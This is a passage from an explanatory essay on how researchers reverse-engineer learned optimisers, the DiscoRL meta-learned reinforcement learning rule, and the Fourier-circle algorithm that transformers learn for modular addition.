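Some training rules are neural networks rather than formulas. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues trained neural networks to act as optimisers. Each network receives a weight's gradient, updates an internal state made of many numbers, and returns a change to the weight. The researchers trained one for each of four small problems, the largest of which was a digit-recognition network with 82,250 parameters. The trained optimisers beat three standard ones, each using the best of 2,500 settings the researchers had tried.

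To find out why, the researchers froze the optimiser's internal state, varied the gradient and plotted how the weight changed. Each standard technique has a recognisable plot. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line, and momentum shifts the line up or down. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. They also looked for internal states that the optimiser would stay in if the gradient didn't change. Near such a state, a complicated network behaves almost like a linear system, which people know how to analyse.

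They found several familiar techniques:

- **Momentum.** Near its resting state, the optimiser kept a running average of past gradients. In some cases the rate at which this average faded exactly matched the best setting for ordinary momentum, and the optimiser then performed no better than ordinary momentum.
- **Gradient clipping.** The plots flattened for large gradients. The optimisers relied on this more for problems in which large gradients were common.
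- **Learning-rate schedules.** People often reduce the learning rate as training goes on. When the researchers gave the optimisers a gradient of zero at every step, two of the four still changed their learning rates over time, so they had a built-in schedule.
- **Adaptation.** Large gradients pushed the internal state into a region where the learning rate was lower. Standard optimisers do something similar, but by a different mechanism.

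The digit-recognition optimiser also used different learning rates for different layers. The researchers think it tells the layers apart by the size of their gradients, but they stress that they found only a correlation.

Knowing these mechanisms makes the learned optimisers less mysterious and lets people predict how one will respond to a sudden large gradient. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues write that they "still lack a holistic picture" of how the parts work together. They suggest that someone might be able to build a compact optimiser from the mechanisms they found, which would be a test like the one Lu and colleagues' formula passed. Until someone does this, nobody can tell how much of the learned optimisers' advantage comes from the mechanisms people recognised.

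### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, is a much larger rule of this kind. Most reinforcement learning agents predict something people have defined, such as the expected total reward after an action. DiscoRL agents also output a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. A neural network, the meta-network, takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and sets targets for the agent's behaviour and for these extra numbers. The agent then adjusts its weights to move towards the targets.

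The meta-network started random, so agents at first learned nothing useful from it. The researchers trained a large population of agents with it, measured how well they did, and changed the meta-network to make the agents better. It therefore had to develop both a use for the unlabelled numbers and a way of training agents to predict them. An earlier system by some of the same researchers had done this on simple tasks. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) reports that the earlier system developed its own alternative to predicting total reward.

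The researchers discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and a later version, Disco103, using 103 environments. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, including games that the search hadn't used.

They also examined what the unlabelled numbers had come to represent. The numbers contained information about important events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards, and about how undecided the agent would be over its next actions. Nobody had told the agents to predict either, so this is a finding about the rule, but it doesn't show how the meta-network uses the information.

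Google DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, and two papers from November 2026 study it. In *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), small agents learned six human-designed tasks with either Disco103 or DQN, a well-known human-designed method. Disco103 did better on two of the Atari games, averaging 874 against DQN's 409 on Qbert. It did worse on the other four tasks, scoring 1.6 against 9.2 on Breakout. The scores varied widely between agents, and DiscoRL's developers had used much larger agents and longer training, so this isn't a fair measure of how good the rule is. It does show how little people can predict about the rule, since no one could have worked out from the published accounts which two tasks it would do better on.

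Gaspard also used the same procedure to discover a new rule, using 16 artificial games generated from random neural networks. After about 616 GPU-hours, the new rule outperformed its untrained version on all 26 games tested, though DQN still did better on most. So one independent researcher can produce a working rule of this kind without knowing how it works.

In the other paper, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), researchers used Disco103 to train agents whose partners were also learning. These agents behaved differently from agents trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for groups. The difference remained when the researchers varied the size of the networks, the information available to MAPPO and, in 432 runs, the learning rate and another setting. They conclude that the difference is "an intrinsic property of the discovered update rule". This narrows down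 the cause but doesn't identify what in the rule produces the difference.

### Explaining the design and explaining the trained network

Explaining why a training rule or architecture works is different from explaining how the trained weights of a network built with it turn inputs into answers. The proof about Lion shows a good deal about the rule's design. It also shows that no trained weight will exceed 1/λ, but not what the weights compute. For DiscoRL, explaining the design also means explaining trained weights, because the design is itself a set of them.

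A network can be hard to explain even when humans designed its architecture. The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, is a human design that a textbook can describe in a few pages. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo a fixed number. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 = 37. At first the networks only memorised the examples they had seen. Much later, and apparently suddenly, they began to get new sums right, a phenomenon called grokking.

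The researchers found that the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2.

A network can't turn a dial, but it can store each number as the cosine and sine of its angle. It can then combine two angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

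cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The correct answer is at an angle of zero, so it scores 1, the highest possible value.

With 113 numbers on one circle, this isn't reliable, because the neighbours of the correct answer score 0.998 and a small error could change the result. The network therefore uses several circles, each with a different angle between one number and the next. If the angle on a second circle is 40 times as large, a neighbour of the correct answer scores −0.61 there. Over both circles, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong one about 1.91, a gap nearly 60 times as large as before. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight such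 circles, each corresponding to a frequency.

Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by removing particular frequencies from the network and checking the effect. They also used it to measure progress inside the network during training, and found that the circular structure had been growing gradually while the network still appeared only to memorise. The network improved suddenly when training removed the memorised answers. The explanation predicts the network's behaviour very well, but nobody could have found it by studying the transformer's design, which contains no circles or angles.

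It also took several years to complete, even though the task was one of the simplest anyone could choose. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the idea to other operations, such as carrying out one rearrangement of objects after another, by using matrices in place of rotations. Other kinds of arithmetic were harder to explain. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some operations have no neat formula for a network to find, so it measures general signs of structure, such as how few frequencies dominate. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) still described fully understanding how transformers do modular addition as a challenge, particularly in theory.

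In February 2026, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gave an account of how a trained network combines its frequencies and why training produces them. It attributes the choice of frequencies to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which features that start well in the random initial weights come to dominate. The account covers two-layer networks, which are simpler than transformers.

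Researchers also had to revise the original account. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* recounts how a later team found that changing the training settings could lead a network to solve modular addition in a qualitatively different way. Architecture also mattered, because simple one-layer networks used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, or 56 for 113 numbers, while transformers used far fewer. Two networks can therefore give the same correct answers by different methods, depending on how they were trained. The optimiser is part of training, so replacing AdamW with Lion might change the method a network learns, and reading Lion's three lines would not reveal whether it does.
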